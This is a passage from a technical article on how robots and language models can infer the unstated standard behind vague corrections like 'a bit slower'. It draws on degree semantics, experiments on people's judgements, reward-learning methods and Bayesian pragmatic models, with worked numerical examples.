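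Kennedy and McNally offer two ways to avoid that conclusion. The first, based on work by the linguist Peter Lasersohn, is that "the theatre is empty" is strictly false but close enough to the truth for the conversation. The second is that people measure more finely in some situations than in others. A line of 11¾ inches may count as reaching the maximum on a ruler marked only in half inches, but not on one marked in sixteenths.

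Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2010), in *Meaning and Context in Gradable Adjectives*, tested whether people treat the two kinds of adjective differently. Thirty children and 24 adults saw pairs of objects and heard requests such as "Please give me the long one", which implies that exactly one object is long. Given two short rods, a listener can still comply by shifting the standard for "long" to a point between their lengths. The researchers expected this to fail for absolute adjectives, because two disks that both have spots are both spotted, and if neither of two jars is full, there is no full one to give.

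The table shows the percentage of participants who handed over the object with more of the property:

| Request and objects | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The big one", two small blocks | 90 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
| "The long one", two short rods | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| "The spotted one", two spotted disks | 20 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| "The full one", two jars that aren't full | 60 | 70 | 70 | 12 |

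The adults behaved as predicted. They weren't hearing "the full one" as "the fuller one", because then they would have handed over the fuller jar.

The children's responses are harder to explain, since 20 of the 30 handed over the fuller jar. Eighteen of the children had taken part in a separate test in which none of them called that jar full, but 11 of these 18 still gave it when asked for "the full one". All 15 children who saw this pair before a pair with a truly full jar handed over the fuller jar, compared with 5 of the 15 who saw it afterwards. Seeing a full jar may have reminded the children what "full" means, or the requests for "the long one" just before may have encouraged them to move the standard. Syrett and colleagues conclude from the children's response times that moving a standard and tolerating imprecision are different processes.

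The adult results are clear, but they cover only four adjectives, and all the participants were undergraduates on a linguistics course. *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* offers some further support. It reports an experiment on what people infer when a speaker chooses a weaker word over a stronger one. Participants were more likely to infer that the stronger word did not apply when that word marked the end of a scale. But they rarely inferred "not spotless" from "clean", which makes sense if "clean" already refers to the end of the scale and "spotless" only adds precision.

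This evidence favours keeping the goal and the tolerance as separate settings. If the user says a path 0.75 cm off the line still isn't straight, the robot should tighten its tolerance and keep zero deviation as the goal. If the user says 0.6 m/s still isn't slow, the robot has learned that the user's threshold for "slow" is below 0.6 m/s, but not how far below.

When the robot pours coffee, the scale for "fuller" ends at the brim, but a cup filled to the brim will probably spill on the way, so the robot needs a tolerance from the start. If the user says "fuller" when the cup is at 60%, the robot could stop at 90% and pour more only if the user asks again.

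### When context moves the end

The scale for some adjectives has an end in one use and none in another. In Kennedy and McNally's example, one region of a country can be drier than another although both are dry. But if the glasses are drier than the plates, the plates aren't dry. A robot told to get a glass "drier" can therefore aim to remove all the water, while a robot that controls the air in a greenhouse needs a target humidity. The word alone doesn't determine whether the scale has an end, so the system also has to consider the object.

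The object can also affect how the robot measures progress. "The meat is half cooked" may mean that all of it is half done or that half of it is fully done. A robot could make a table "cleaner" by wiping half of it spotless or by removing half the dirt everywhere. Both measures reach zero when the table is completely clean, but a user who says "a bit cleaner" could be annoyed if the robot uses the wrong one.

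The link between the end of a scale and the end of a change is also weaker than the stopping rules suggest. In *Telic Senses of Deadjectival Verbs*, Kearns (2007) argues that a change can finish once the adjective applies, even if the thing hasn't reached the highest degree. For example, "the sky darkened in an hour" can be true even if the sky didn't become completely dark. Kennedy and Beth Levin reply that someone who says this is using "the sky" loosely to mean most of it. McNally answers that this doesn't help if the speaker means how deep the darkness is, not how far it has spread.

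McNally adds examples from ordinary instructions, such as soup cooling in ten minutes without getting as cold as possible. Kennedy and Levin say that the verb "cool" has acquired a conventional finishing point, such as room temperature, but McNally finds this less convincing with each further example. People finish sharpening pencils, although a pencil has no maximum sharpness. They also finish drying fruit while it still contains moisture, because the recipe requires it to be leathery. McNally argues that a change has a finishing point whenever people can clearly identify the standard, and that the standard is usually easier to identify if the scale has an end.

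With a stopping rule based only on the adjective, a robot told "drier" would therefore remove all the moisture and ruin the fruit. The instructions McNally quotes for sweetening wine give no target. The winemaker adds sugar, tastes the wine and repeats until it tastes right.

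## Errors that follow when the standard is left implicit

After "a bit slower", the arm now carries the full cup at 0.6 m/s and the user is content. The next job is urgent. The arm has to deliver a sturdy box, which it used to carry at 1.6 m/s, and nobody has said anything about boxes. Its speed depends on what the robot keeps from the earlier correction:

| What stays the same | Calculation | Speed of the box |
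|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.6 | 0.6 m/s |
| The difference | 1.6 − 0.2 | 1.4 m/s |
| The ratio | 1.6 × 0.6 / 0.8 | 1.2 m/s |
| The position in the comparison class | 1.5 − 0.2 | 1.3 m/s |

The last row uses an assumed average speed of 0.7 m/s for cups, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.5 m/s for boxes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The accepted speed for the cup is one standard deviation below average, and the equivalent speed for a box is 1.3 m/s.

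Each row corresponds to a way of storing the correction. The reward −(v − 0.6)² keeps the target, an offset of −0.2 m/s keeps the difference, and a multiplier of 0.75 keeps the ratio. The reward −wv − c/v also keeps the ratio, although nobody chose it for that reason. The correction raised w from 1 to 1.78, and the urgency of the new job raises c to 2.56, so the best speed is √(2.56 / 1.78) = 1.2 m/s. For any value of c, the best speed is 75% of what it was before the correction. Rescaling scores by their average and spread, separately for each kind of job, keeps the position. If cups and boxes share one comparison class, the same position means the same speed, so the box travels at 0.6 m/s, as it does with the fixed target.

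Leaving the box at 1.6 m/s is also an interpretation, because it treats the correction as applying only to cups. That may be right, since a box can't spill. If the user does want 1.6 m/s, and the true reward is −v − 2.56/v, the three middle speeds lose 0.03 to 0.13 points, but 0.6 m/s loses 1.67.

The box is one case of a wider problem. Experiments have shown some of the following errors directly, while others only follow from how the methods work:

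| Error | Hidden assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong anchor | The user compares with whatever the robot is doing now | Observed in people's feedback and in one robot; derived for spoken comparatives |
| "Slower" stored as "slow" | A relative request expresses a lasting taste | Derived for robots; language models have made a related error |
| Local correction applied everywhere | The correction holds in every context | Observed in language models; derived for robots |
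| Silence read as full approval | People correct everything they dislike | Missed corrections observed; harm to the reward derived |
| Drifting standard | The user judges by the same standard next month | Drift observed in people; harm to the reward derived |
| Pooled thresholds | Everyone has the same standard | Proved in theory and observed with mixed labels for chatbots; derived for speed |

### Measuring from the wrong anchor

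A user who says "slower" may be comparing the arm with its current speed, its previous attempt or the behaviour they expected. Even the current speed is hard to determine, because people react late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) puts the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The first delivery of the cup took only 1.5 seconds, so the arm could already be braking when the user speaks. If it has slowed to 0.4 m/s and the robot subtracts 0.2 m/s, the next delivery will move at only 0.2 m/s.

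Feedback also depends on the learner's previous attempts. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. After every step, participants moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (50). For two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On average, participants rated its first step 9.8 if they had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 if they had seen acceptable behaviour and −10.8 if they had seen good behaviour. They were evidently judging the step against what the dog had done before.

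A robot that ignores the standard behind a trainer's feedback can unlearn correct behaviour. TAMER, an older method, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of how good an action is. Researchers using TAMER gave a small wheeled robot many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward, because that one small reward had lowered its estimate for staying still. The researchers' own method, COACH, treats feedback as the difference between an action and the robot's current behaviour, so any reward makes the action more likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers.

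People can also judge a robot against what they expect of it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. People corrected the competent arm for smaller deviations, except when its movements hid where it was going, although the researchers had expected people to give it more leeway. They also corrected 9.8% of the competent arm's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the weak arm's. The researchers suggest that people expected more of the competent arm, but they did not measure those expectations. If they are right, "slower" may indicate a smaller fault when the arm usually moves well.

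In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 120 people doing the same task. Seven features of the movement so far predicted corrections better than path efficiency alone. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved some predictions, which suggests that people attend more to whether the arm moves as expected than to how far it still has to go.

The anchor may have nothing to do with the robot. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, people overestimated a car's speed when it was chasing or overtaking other cars in curves, and underestimated it when the car in front was pulling away on a straight. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that numbers and text presented as anchors changed people's ratings of chatbots. A fast machine next to the arm, or a speed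 display above it, could plausibly affect what a user means by "slower".

If corrections work when the arm moves steadily but go wrong when its speed varies, the robot may be using the wrong standard of comparison. It should record the speeds the user saw during the last second or so, as well as the previous attempt, and interpret the correction relative to those rather than to the speed at the instant the correction arrived.

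### Storing "slower" as "slow"

An assistant that keeps notes about its users might record "a bit slower" as "prefers slow deliveries". The note omits both the speed the user was comparing against and the size of the change. If "slow" means 0.3 m/s for full cups, the next cup will travel at half the speed the user accepted. For the box, the robot might reuse 0.6 m/s as its definition of "slow", which is the worst reading in the first table.

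The models that Mikami and colleagues tested made the inference behind this error when they concluded that Taro is heavy because he is heavier than Hanako. It is only a deduction that a robot would carry the error into its memory. A likely sign would be a user asking for "slower", accepting the result, and then having to say "faster" about the next cup.

The remedy is to store the comparison itself: a full cup, 0.8 m/s shown, "a bit slower" requested, 0.6 m/s accepted. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat physical corrections in a similar way. They used 876 corrections to train a function V that scores behaviour, and assumed only that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced:

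V(corrected movement) > V(planned movement)

They did not assume that the corrected movement was the best one, but the comparisons were particularly effective for inferring where the person wanted an object to go. For the cup, the same rule gives V(0.6) > V(0.8), which leaves open whether the user would prefer 0.55 m/s to 0.6 m/s.

### Applying a local correction everywhere

An update like QuickLAP's changes a weight that every job shares, so raising w to 1.78 for the full cup also slows the box to 1.2 m/s and an empty cup to 0.6 m/s.

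Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured this error in a language model. They wrote or generated 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some contexts, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. They then measured how far each method changed the model's answers in the requested direction where the feedback applied, and by how much it changed them in either direction where it didn't. On both measures, 0 means no change and 1 is the largest possible change:

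| Method | Where the feedback applied | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt already included an instruction to use the feedback only where it applied. C3PO, the researchers' method, trains the model on revised answers to relevant questions and on its original answers to other questions. These other questions include near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular. For the cup, the near misses would be an empty cup, a cup with a lid and a sturdy box.

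The model was a small one from 2023, but newer systems make the same kind of mistake. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots bring up what they remember about a user where it doesn't belong. Agents with a memory scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than the same agents without one. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) attributes the problem to a bias rather than poor understanding. Just telling a model that its goal was to write an answer made it more inclined to apply a stored preference, although it could still tell which preferences fit. A better threshold for applying preferences may therefore help more than a better description of the context.

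For the arm, a designer can make the extra penalty depend on the load:

R = −v − 0.78 · s · v − c/v

Here, s is 1 when the arm carries a full, open cup and 0 otherwise. The full cup still travels at 0.6 m/s, but the empty cup returns to 0.8 m/s and the box to 1.6 m/s. Whoever defines s can easily make it too broad. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* widens "laptop" to "all electronics", which is sensible when the danger is spilled coffee, but widening "full cup" to "all containers" would slow the empty ones unnecessarily.

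A robot can also learn such conditions from the corrections. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) describes an agent that has to wipe away marker vigorously and almonds gently. It starts with no concept of "marker" or "gently", and learns what the words mean and which manner suits which context through trial and error and remarks such as "no, gently". In a robot without this ability, the error would show up as changes in jobs that nobody had commented on, followed by complaints that depend on the object, such as the user repeatedly saying "faster" about boxes but never about cups.

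### Reading silence as full approval

The simulated teacher in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) corrects the robot only when its loss exceeds a threshold, which represents how picky the teacher is. A user of the arm may behave similarly:

silence at speed v: |v − v\*| ≤ τ

The user's target speed is v\*, and their tolerance is τ (tau). If τ is 0.1 m/s and the user says nothing at 0.7 m/s, the target lies between 0.6 and 0.8 m/s. A robot that takes this silence to mean 0.7 m/s is ideal will stay 0.1 m/s too fast for the user with the cup, whose target is 0.6 m/s but who doesn't find the difference worth mentioning. If the user also said nothing at 0.55 m/s, the robot could narrow the target to between 0.6 and 0.65 m/s, but only if it knew τ.

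People also miss faults they would want to correct. In the study with 60 participants, they failed to correct 11.3% of the attempts in which the weak arm was about to fail, compared with 2.8% for the competent arm. Together with the success rates, these figures imply that roughly a quarter of the weak arm's uncorrected attempts were failures, but only about 1% of the competent arm's. The paper reports these shares as 4.1% for the weak arm and 7.1% for the competent arm, which doesn't fit its other figures. Its advice to trust a lack of correction less when the robot is *competent* rests on the reported shares, so it is safer to rely on the rates of missed corrections. The arm only appeared to learn, so the study didn't measure how missed corrections would affect a learned reward.

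A user who doesn't intervene during a movement may just be waiting to see what happens. Many of the 120 participants in the timing study intervened only near the end. Wang and Fitzgerald therefore assume that the value of the robot's behaviour varies before a correction. They tried two versions of this assumption, one in which the value falls steadily until the person steps in and one in which it rises to a peak and then falls. Comparisons based on this earlier behaviour were good for forecasting corrections. Combined with the comparisons between corrected and planned movements, they worked well for both forecasting corrections and inferring the goal, even for people the system had not seen in training.

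The meaning of a user's silence also depends on the user's other options. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or speak to it. Likewise, a user who quietly takes the cup out of the gripper has not approved of the delivery. Frequent takeovers, or long silences that end in a large correction, would suggest that the robot has mistaken tolerance for approval. A designer can address this by treating silence as evidence for a range of targets, and widening that range for a robot that often fails.

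### A standard that drifts

Even an accurate record of someone's standard can go out of date. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such drift in 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can prefer one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study included only votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

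For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% across all the votes in the analysis. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

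Degree semantics would predict this pattern if the standard moved, because "bad", unlike "better", depends on a standard. A robot that learns from "slower" should likewise be less affected by drift than one that learns from "too slow" or "fine", but drift can still affect it because the user's target can move too.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the change, since the trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain it either, since votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers were also stricter from their first vote. The data can't show whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws.

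A strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, but speed may work differently. In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017) showed people videos of walkers or runners. After 30 seconds of slow motion, normal speed looked too fast, and after 30 seconds of fast-forward, the video had to play faster than normal to look natural. The effect was weaker but still clear when they scrambled the picture so that nobody could recognise a person. Each experiment had only five participants and none used a robot, but a user who has just watched the arm move at 0.3 m/s might well find 0.6 m/s too fast.

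The damage from drift depends on its pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that independent changes in a person's state act like noise and largely average out over many labels, but changes that keep pushing judgements in the same direction do not. Suppose the user wanted 0.6 m/s in January and wants 0.5 m/s in June. A robot that gives all corrections equal weight would settle near 0.55 m/s, which matches neither preference and is now too fast.

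New complaints about an unchanged delivery may mean the user's standard has shifted, but a worn motor or a spill that the robot missed could also cause them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) notes that if all reviewers' standards drift together, the effect looks the same as a change in the agent they are scoring. Chen and colleagues solved this with fixed references. They estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include a given model and subtracted it from that model's results, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. For the arm, a designer could occasionally repeat a delivery at exactly 0.6 m/s and see whether the user's reaction has changed. If it has, the robot should follow the new preference, and the designer should stop treating the old corrections as current.

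### Pooling people with different thresholds

Many systems combine several people's choices into one reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options in such data by their *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

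Suppose two people share the arm, one with a target of 0.4 m/s and the other with a target of 0.8 m/s. They compare deliveries at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s, and always choose the speed closer to their own target. Each speed wins half of its comparisons, so the pooled reward is the same for all three and gives the robot no reason to prefer one over another.

If a third person with a target of 0.6 m/s joins, 0.6 m/s wins two thirds of its comparisons and becomes the best speed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this tendency to favour compromises that no group strongly objects to. But if the third person's target is 0.8 m/s, 0.8 m/s wins, and the person who wanted 0.4 m/s may spill every cup. How much that person minds makes no difference, because each choice counts once.

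In the clearest test of pooling, Siththaranjan and colleagues used data in which some raters had judged which chatbot response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They tested the learned rewards on pairs of responses to prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. The reward trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the reward trained on both criteria.

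Their remedy is to learn a range of possible rewards for each option, with a mean and a variance. The share of the variation that the options themselves explain is then:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

A low r² suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or criterion, affects the choices. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. Another version of the method, which gave more weight to the worst plausible reward, cut the share of harmful choices to 13.4%. A robot could use the same idea to avoid a speed that one member of the household strongly dislikes.

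In theory, spoken corrections add a further bias. Someone who complains about any deviation above 0.05 m/s will give many more corrections than someone who tolerates 0.2 m/s. If the robot pools all the corrections, the pickier person's preferences count for more.

When the system knows who is speaking, it can learn a separate target and tolerance for each person. For a new user there would be too little data, and a group average might be a better start. Estimating how people differ also requires them to judge some of the same behaviour. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the two-week period in which an agent did its work explained 1.4% of the variation in its scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers. In a household, each person could react to the same few deliveries of the cup, so that the robot could distinguish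 a stricter user from one who had happened to see faster deliveries.

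## Inferring the unstated standard and asking about it

A robot that learns the wrong standard from one correction will get later jobs wrong too. It needs to estimate the user's unstated standard and detect when the estimate is too poor to act on. People make such estimates whenever someone asks for "the tall one", and experiments have shown roughly how.

### How people set a standard

Young children can infer an unstated standard. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, showed four-year-olds nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", from 1 to 9 inches high, and had them pick out the tall and the short ones. Adding four taller or four shorter pimwits shifted the children's choices. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, conclude from this work that children of this age use words to decide which objects to compare, and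 then set a threshold relative to those objects.

Schmidt, Goodman and Barner (2009), in *How Tall Is Tall?*, compared several formulas for the threshold of "tall". The one that Pezzelle and Fernández adopted, as the best predictor of people's judgements, depends on the range of heights in the comparison class C:

T(C) = Max − k · (Max − Min)

Max and Min are the largest and smallest heights in the class. The value k = 0.29 fitted people's answers best, so anything in the top 29% of the range counts as tall. For the nine pimwits, T is 9 − 0.29 × 8, or 6.68 inches, and the three tallest are tall. If a 13-inch pimwit joins them, T rises to 9.52 inches and none of the original nine is tall any more.

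For "slow", the same rule would count up from the bottom of the range. If the arm has carried full cups at speeds from 0.1 to 0.8 m/s, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.29 × 0.7, which is about 0.3 m/s. But the formula uses only the two extremes, so one delivery at 1.6 m/s, perhaps a box that somebody logged as a cup, would raise the threshold to 0.54 m/s.

The formula also needs a comparison class. "It's warm outside", said in January, could mean warm for winter or warm compared with the whole year. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, found that listeners choose the class by considering what would be remarkable enough for the speaker to mention. Their model estimates the degree x and the class c together:

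P(x, c | u, k) ∝ P(u | x, c) · P(x | k) · P(c | k)

Here u is what the speaker said, and k is what the listener knows about the kind of thing being described, such as that it is a winter day. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener must then divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a day must reach 20°C to be warm for the year and 6°C to be warm for winter. If one winter day in six reaches 6°C and almost none reaches 20°C, somebody who says "warm" in January almost certainly means warm for winter.

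When choosing a comparison class, people also favoured categories that people often name and *basic-level* categories, meaning everyday ones such as "dog" rather than "Great Dane" or "animal". In simple theories, the noun alone determines the class, so a big Great Dane is always big for a Great Dane. In *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues instead treat the noun as only one clue to the class.

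"A bit slower" contains no noun, so the robot has to infer which objects the correction covers. If users have the same preference for everyday categories when they correct a robot, a sensible first guess is that the correction applies to cups, rather than only to espresso cups or to all containers. This guess extrapolates from adjectives to corrections, so the robot should be ready to abandon it.

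### Reasoning about the words a speaker didn't use

A speaker's choice of one word over another is also informative. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three colours and three words. "Blue" fits the first and second colours, "teal" fits only the second, and "dull" fits the first and third. A listener who hears "blue" and considers only its literal meaning gives each of the first two colours a 50% probability.

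But a speaker who meant the second colour could have said "teal", which identifies it with certainty, while "blue" identifies it with a probability of only one half. This speaker therefore says "blue" a third of the time. For the first colour, "blue" and "dull" are equally good, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. A listener who takes this into account gives the first colour a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%.

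The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the psychologist Noah Goodman applied this kind of reasoning to adjectives in a model they published in full in 2017. Its main idea is that the listener doesn't know the threshold in advance and infers it together with the degree. *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, by Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, describes and tests the model.

Suppose someone says that a delivery of a full cup was slow, and the listener wasn't there to see it. The listener estimates its speed x and the threshold θ from:

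P(x, θ | "slow") ∝ P("slow" | x, θ) · P(x) · P(θ)

P(x) is what the listener already believes about the speeds of such deliveries. P(θ) is the same for every threshold, so the listener starts without any opinion about what counts as slow. The remaining term describes a speaker who wants to be informative without wasting effort:

P("slow" | x, θ) ∝ exp(λ · (log P(x | x ≤ θ) − cost))

The logarithm measures how well the word would help a literal-minded listener identify the true speed. The cost is the effort of saying the word, and λ (lambda) determines how consistently the speaker picks the better option.

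If the only alternative is to say nothing, at no cost, P(x) cancels out. Let F be the share of deliveries at or below the threshold. For any delivery that counts as slow, the speaker then says so with probability:

1 / (1 + (F · e^cost)^λ)

With λ = 3, a cost of 1 and an invented set of cup deliveries, the results are:

| Speed | Share of deliveries | Probability that this is the threshold | Probability that the delivery had this speed |
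|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 10% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.4 m/s | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| 0.6 m/s | 40% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.8 m/s | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| 1.0 m/s | 10% | 10% | 1% |

A threshold of 1.0 m/s is improbable because "slow" would then be true of every delivery, and nobody would bother to say it. A threshold of 0.2 m/s would make "slow" very informative but rarely true. The most probable threshold is 0.4 m/s, and the listener's average estimate of the speed falls from 0.6 to 0.39 m/s.

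The same calculation gives a different result for "straight". Many of the poles people see are perfectly straight, so the prior has a peak at the end of the scale, and the inferred threshold is near that end. Lassiter and Goodman therefore don't need Kennedy and McNally's rule that the end of a scale takes priority.

### Where the model departs from people's judgements

Xiang and colleagues tested the model with 48 sets of five pictures, each set showing one kind of object varying by degree, such as candles of five different heights. To measure the prior, they had 97 people pick the most likely object in each set. Another 116 people marked every picture that a sentence such as "It is tall" described. A third group of 135 read that someone had seen, for example, a tall candle, and guessed which of the five it was.

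The table shows how closely the model's predictions matched these answers, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Adjectives | Guesses about the object | Judgements of what the sentence described |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Highest degree as standard ("straight", "full") | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Lowest degree as standard ("bent", "spotted") | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Relative ("tall", "thick") | 0.69 | 0.82 |

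The study's main criticism of the model is that, overall, it predicted people's guesses better than their judgements. Its predictions of judgements were worst for words like "straight", which people rarely accepted for anything short of the maximum but the model treated as relative. For relative adjectives such as "slow", the model predicted judgements better than guesses, and its fit to the guesses was only moderate. A robot needs to make such guesses to choose a speed.

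The prior is another weak point. The model relies on differences between the priors for different types of adjective, but when the researchers used another reasonable method, having people rate every object with a slider, the priors were nearly flat for all types. No theory predicts the model's penalty for saying a word either, so researchers choose the value that fits their data.

Qing and Franke (2014) proposed a rival model in which a community settles on thresholds that work well on average, and listeners already know them. It did slightly better than Lassiter and Goodman's model on the guesses (0.82) and equally well on the judgements (0.60), although it had trouble with "bent" where theirs had trouble with "straight". Xiang and colleagues mixed Qing and Franke's model with a version that took its thresholds from people's own judgements. A mixture of about 62% of the first and 38% of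 the second explained the guesses best.

A robot could combine the two approaches in a similar way, treating the end of the scale as the known standard for "straighter" and inferring a standard only for "slower", where the language doesn't provide one.

### What networks and language models have learned

Pezzelle and Fernández tested whether neural networks could learn the range formula from examples. They generated scenes of five to nine coloured shapes, paired them with sentences such as "The white square is a small square", and had the networks classify each sentence as true or false. To imitate disagreement between speakers, they drew a new k for each scene from a normal distribution centred on 0.29, so even an ideal network would have misclassified some borderline cases.

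| Task | Basic network | Stacked Attention | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Biggest", one kind of shape | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| "Big", one kind of shape | 55% | 93% | 85% |
| "Big object", mixed shapes | 55% | 94% | 93% |
| "Big rectangle", mixed shapes | 55% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The basic network could often find the biggest shape but hardly learned the threshold. The other two learned it, but both were less accurate when they first had to pick out the right comparison class. Pezzelle and Fernández also found that none of the networks formed an abstract meaning for "big" that it could combine freely with other words, as the four-year-olds could with "tall".

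Language models don't need special training to infer an unstated standard. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 a short program describing a tug-of-war game in which players' strengths average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The model assigned probabilities to different thresholds for sentences such as "Jack is very strong", and people used a slider to set thresholds for the same sentences.

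The model's estimates resembled people's for every sentence about strength without negation, but for only half of those with it. It also interpreted phrases such as "very strong for a beginner" much as people did. With "weak", the model consistently set the threshold too high and matched people's answers only on a control sentence about average strength. "Slow" relates to speed as "weak" relates to strength, so an equivalent error would be to call moderately fast deliveries slow.

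Wu and Ong's colour generator uses the same kind of reasoning from the speaker's side. Its score for each candidate colour combines a basic speaker S₀ with the simulated listener L₁:

S₂ ∝ L₁^0.33 · S₀^0.67

The listener added little overall but helped in some of the harder cases, raising the cosine similarity from 0.751 to 0.803 for new starting colours and from 0.603 to 0.690 for new words. For new words, though, the final colours were no closer to the targets, with an average Delta-E of 13.2 with or without the listener. Wu and Ong's problem also differs from the robot's, because their system chooses a colour that would make the starting point easy to guess, while the robot knows the starting point and has to guess the target.

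All these systems are several generations old, and more recent experiments, such as *ColorRef* and Tabach's test of intensity words, mostly test different things. The closest recent evidence comes from Holter and colleagues, whose automated measure of how open a description is to interpretation agreed fairly well with people's ratings. A current model may well handle "weak" without difficulty. A designer can check whether it also handles "slow" by repeating Lipkin and colleagues' test with speeds and a few users.

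### From "slow" to "a bit slower"

In a correction, the unknown degree is the user's target v\*, and the unknown standard is s, the largest difference that this user would call "a bit". Lassiter and Goodman's equation then becomes:

P(v\*, s | "a bit slower") ∝ P("a bit slower" | v\*, s) · P(v\*) · P(s)

Suppose the arm has just moved at 0.8 m/s, and the robot considers four targets equally likely. For each one, it also has an estimate of how often a user with that target would say "a bit slower":

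| Target | Reduction needed | Probability of "a bit slower" | Probability of the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The last column comes from dividing each probability in the third column by their sum, 1.65. The average target is then about 0.61 m/s. A target of 0.2 m/s is still possible, but a user who wanted that would probably have said "much slower".

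The third column already includes the uncertainty about s. The robot might believe that s is 0.1 m/s for 20% of users, 0.2 for 40%, 0.4 for 15% and 0.6 for 5%, and that the remaining 20% would use other words regardless of the difference. For a target of 0.4 m/s, the reduction counts as "a bit" only if s is at least 0.4, which gives 15% + 5% = 20%.

Suppose the robot now plays it safe, since a spill is worse than a delay, and carries the next cup at 0.5 m/s. The user says "slightly faster". If "slightly" covers the same differences as "a bit", a user with a target of 0.6 m/s would say this with probability 0.8, and one with a target of 0.7 m/s with probability 0.6. For the two lower targets, the robot allows a 1% chance that the user misspoke. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives:

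| Target | Before "slightly faster" | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.48 | 0.499 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.36 | 0.499 |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Two vague phrases have almost eliminated half the options, and the average is now 0.65 m/s. They can't separate the remaining two, 0.6 and 0.7, because the first phrase favoured 0.7 by exactly as much as the second favoured 0.6.

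The robot can learn what the user means by "a bit" at the same time. If the user later accepts 0.6 m/s, they must have called a reduction of 0.2 m/s "a bit", which rules out s = 0.1. The probabilities for 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 then become 67%, 25% and 8%, and the robot can use them to interpret this user's next "a bit". This assumes that the user means the same thing by "a bit" each time and that their target speed didn't change between deliveries.

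### Carrying the estimate to other objects

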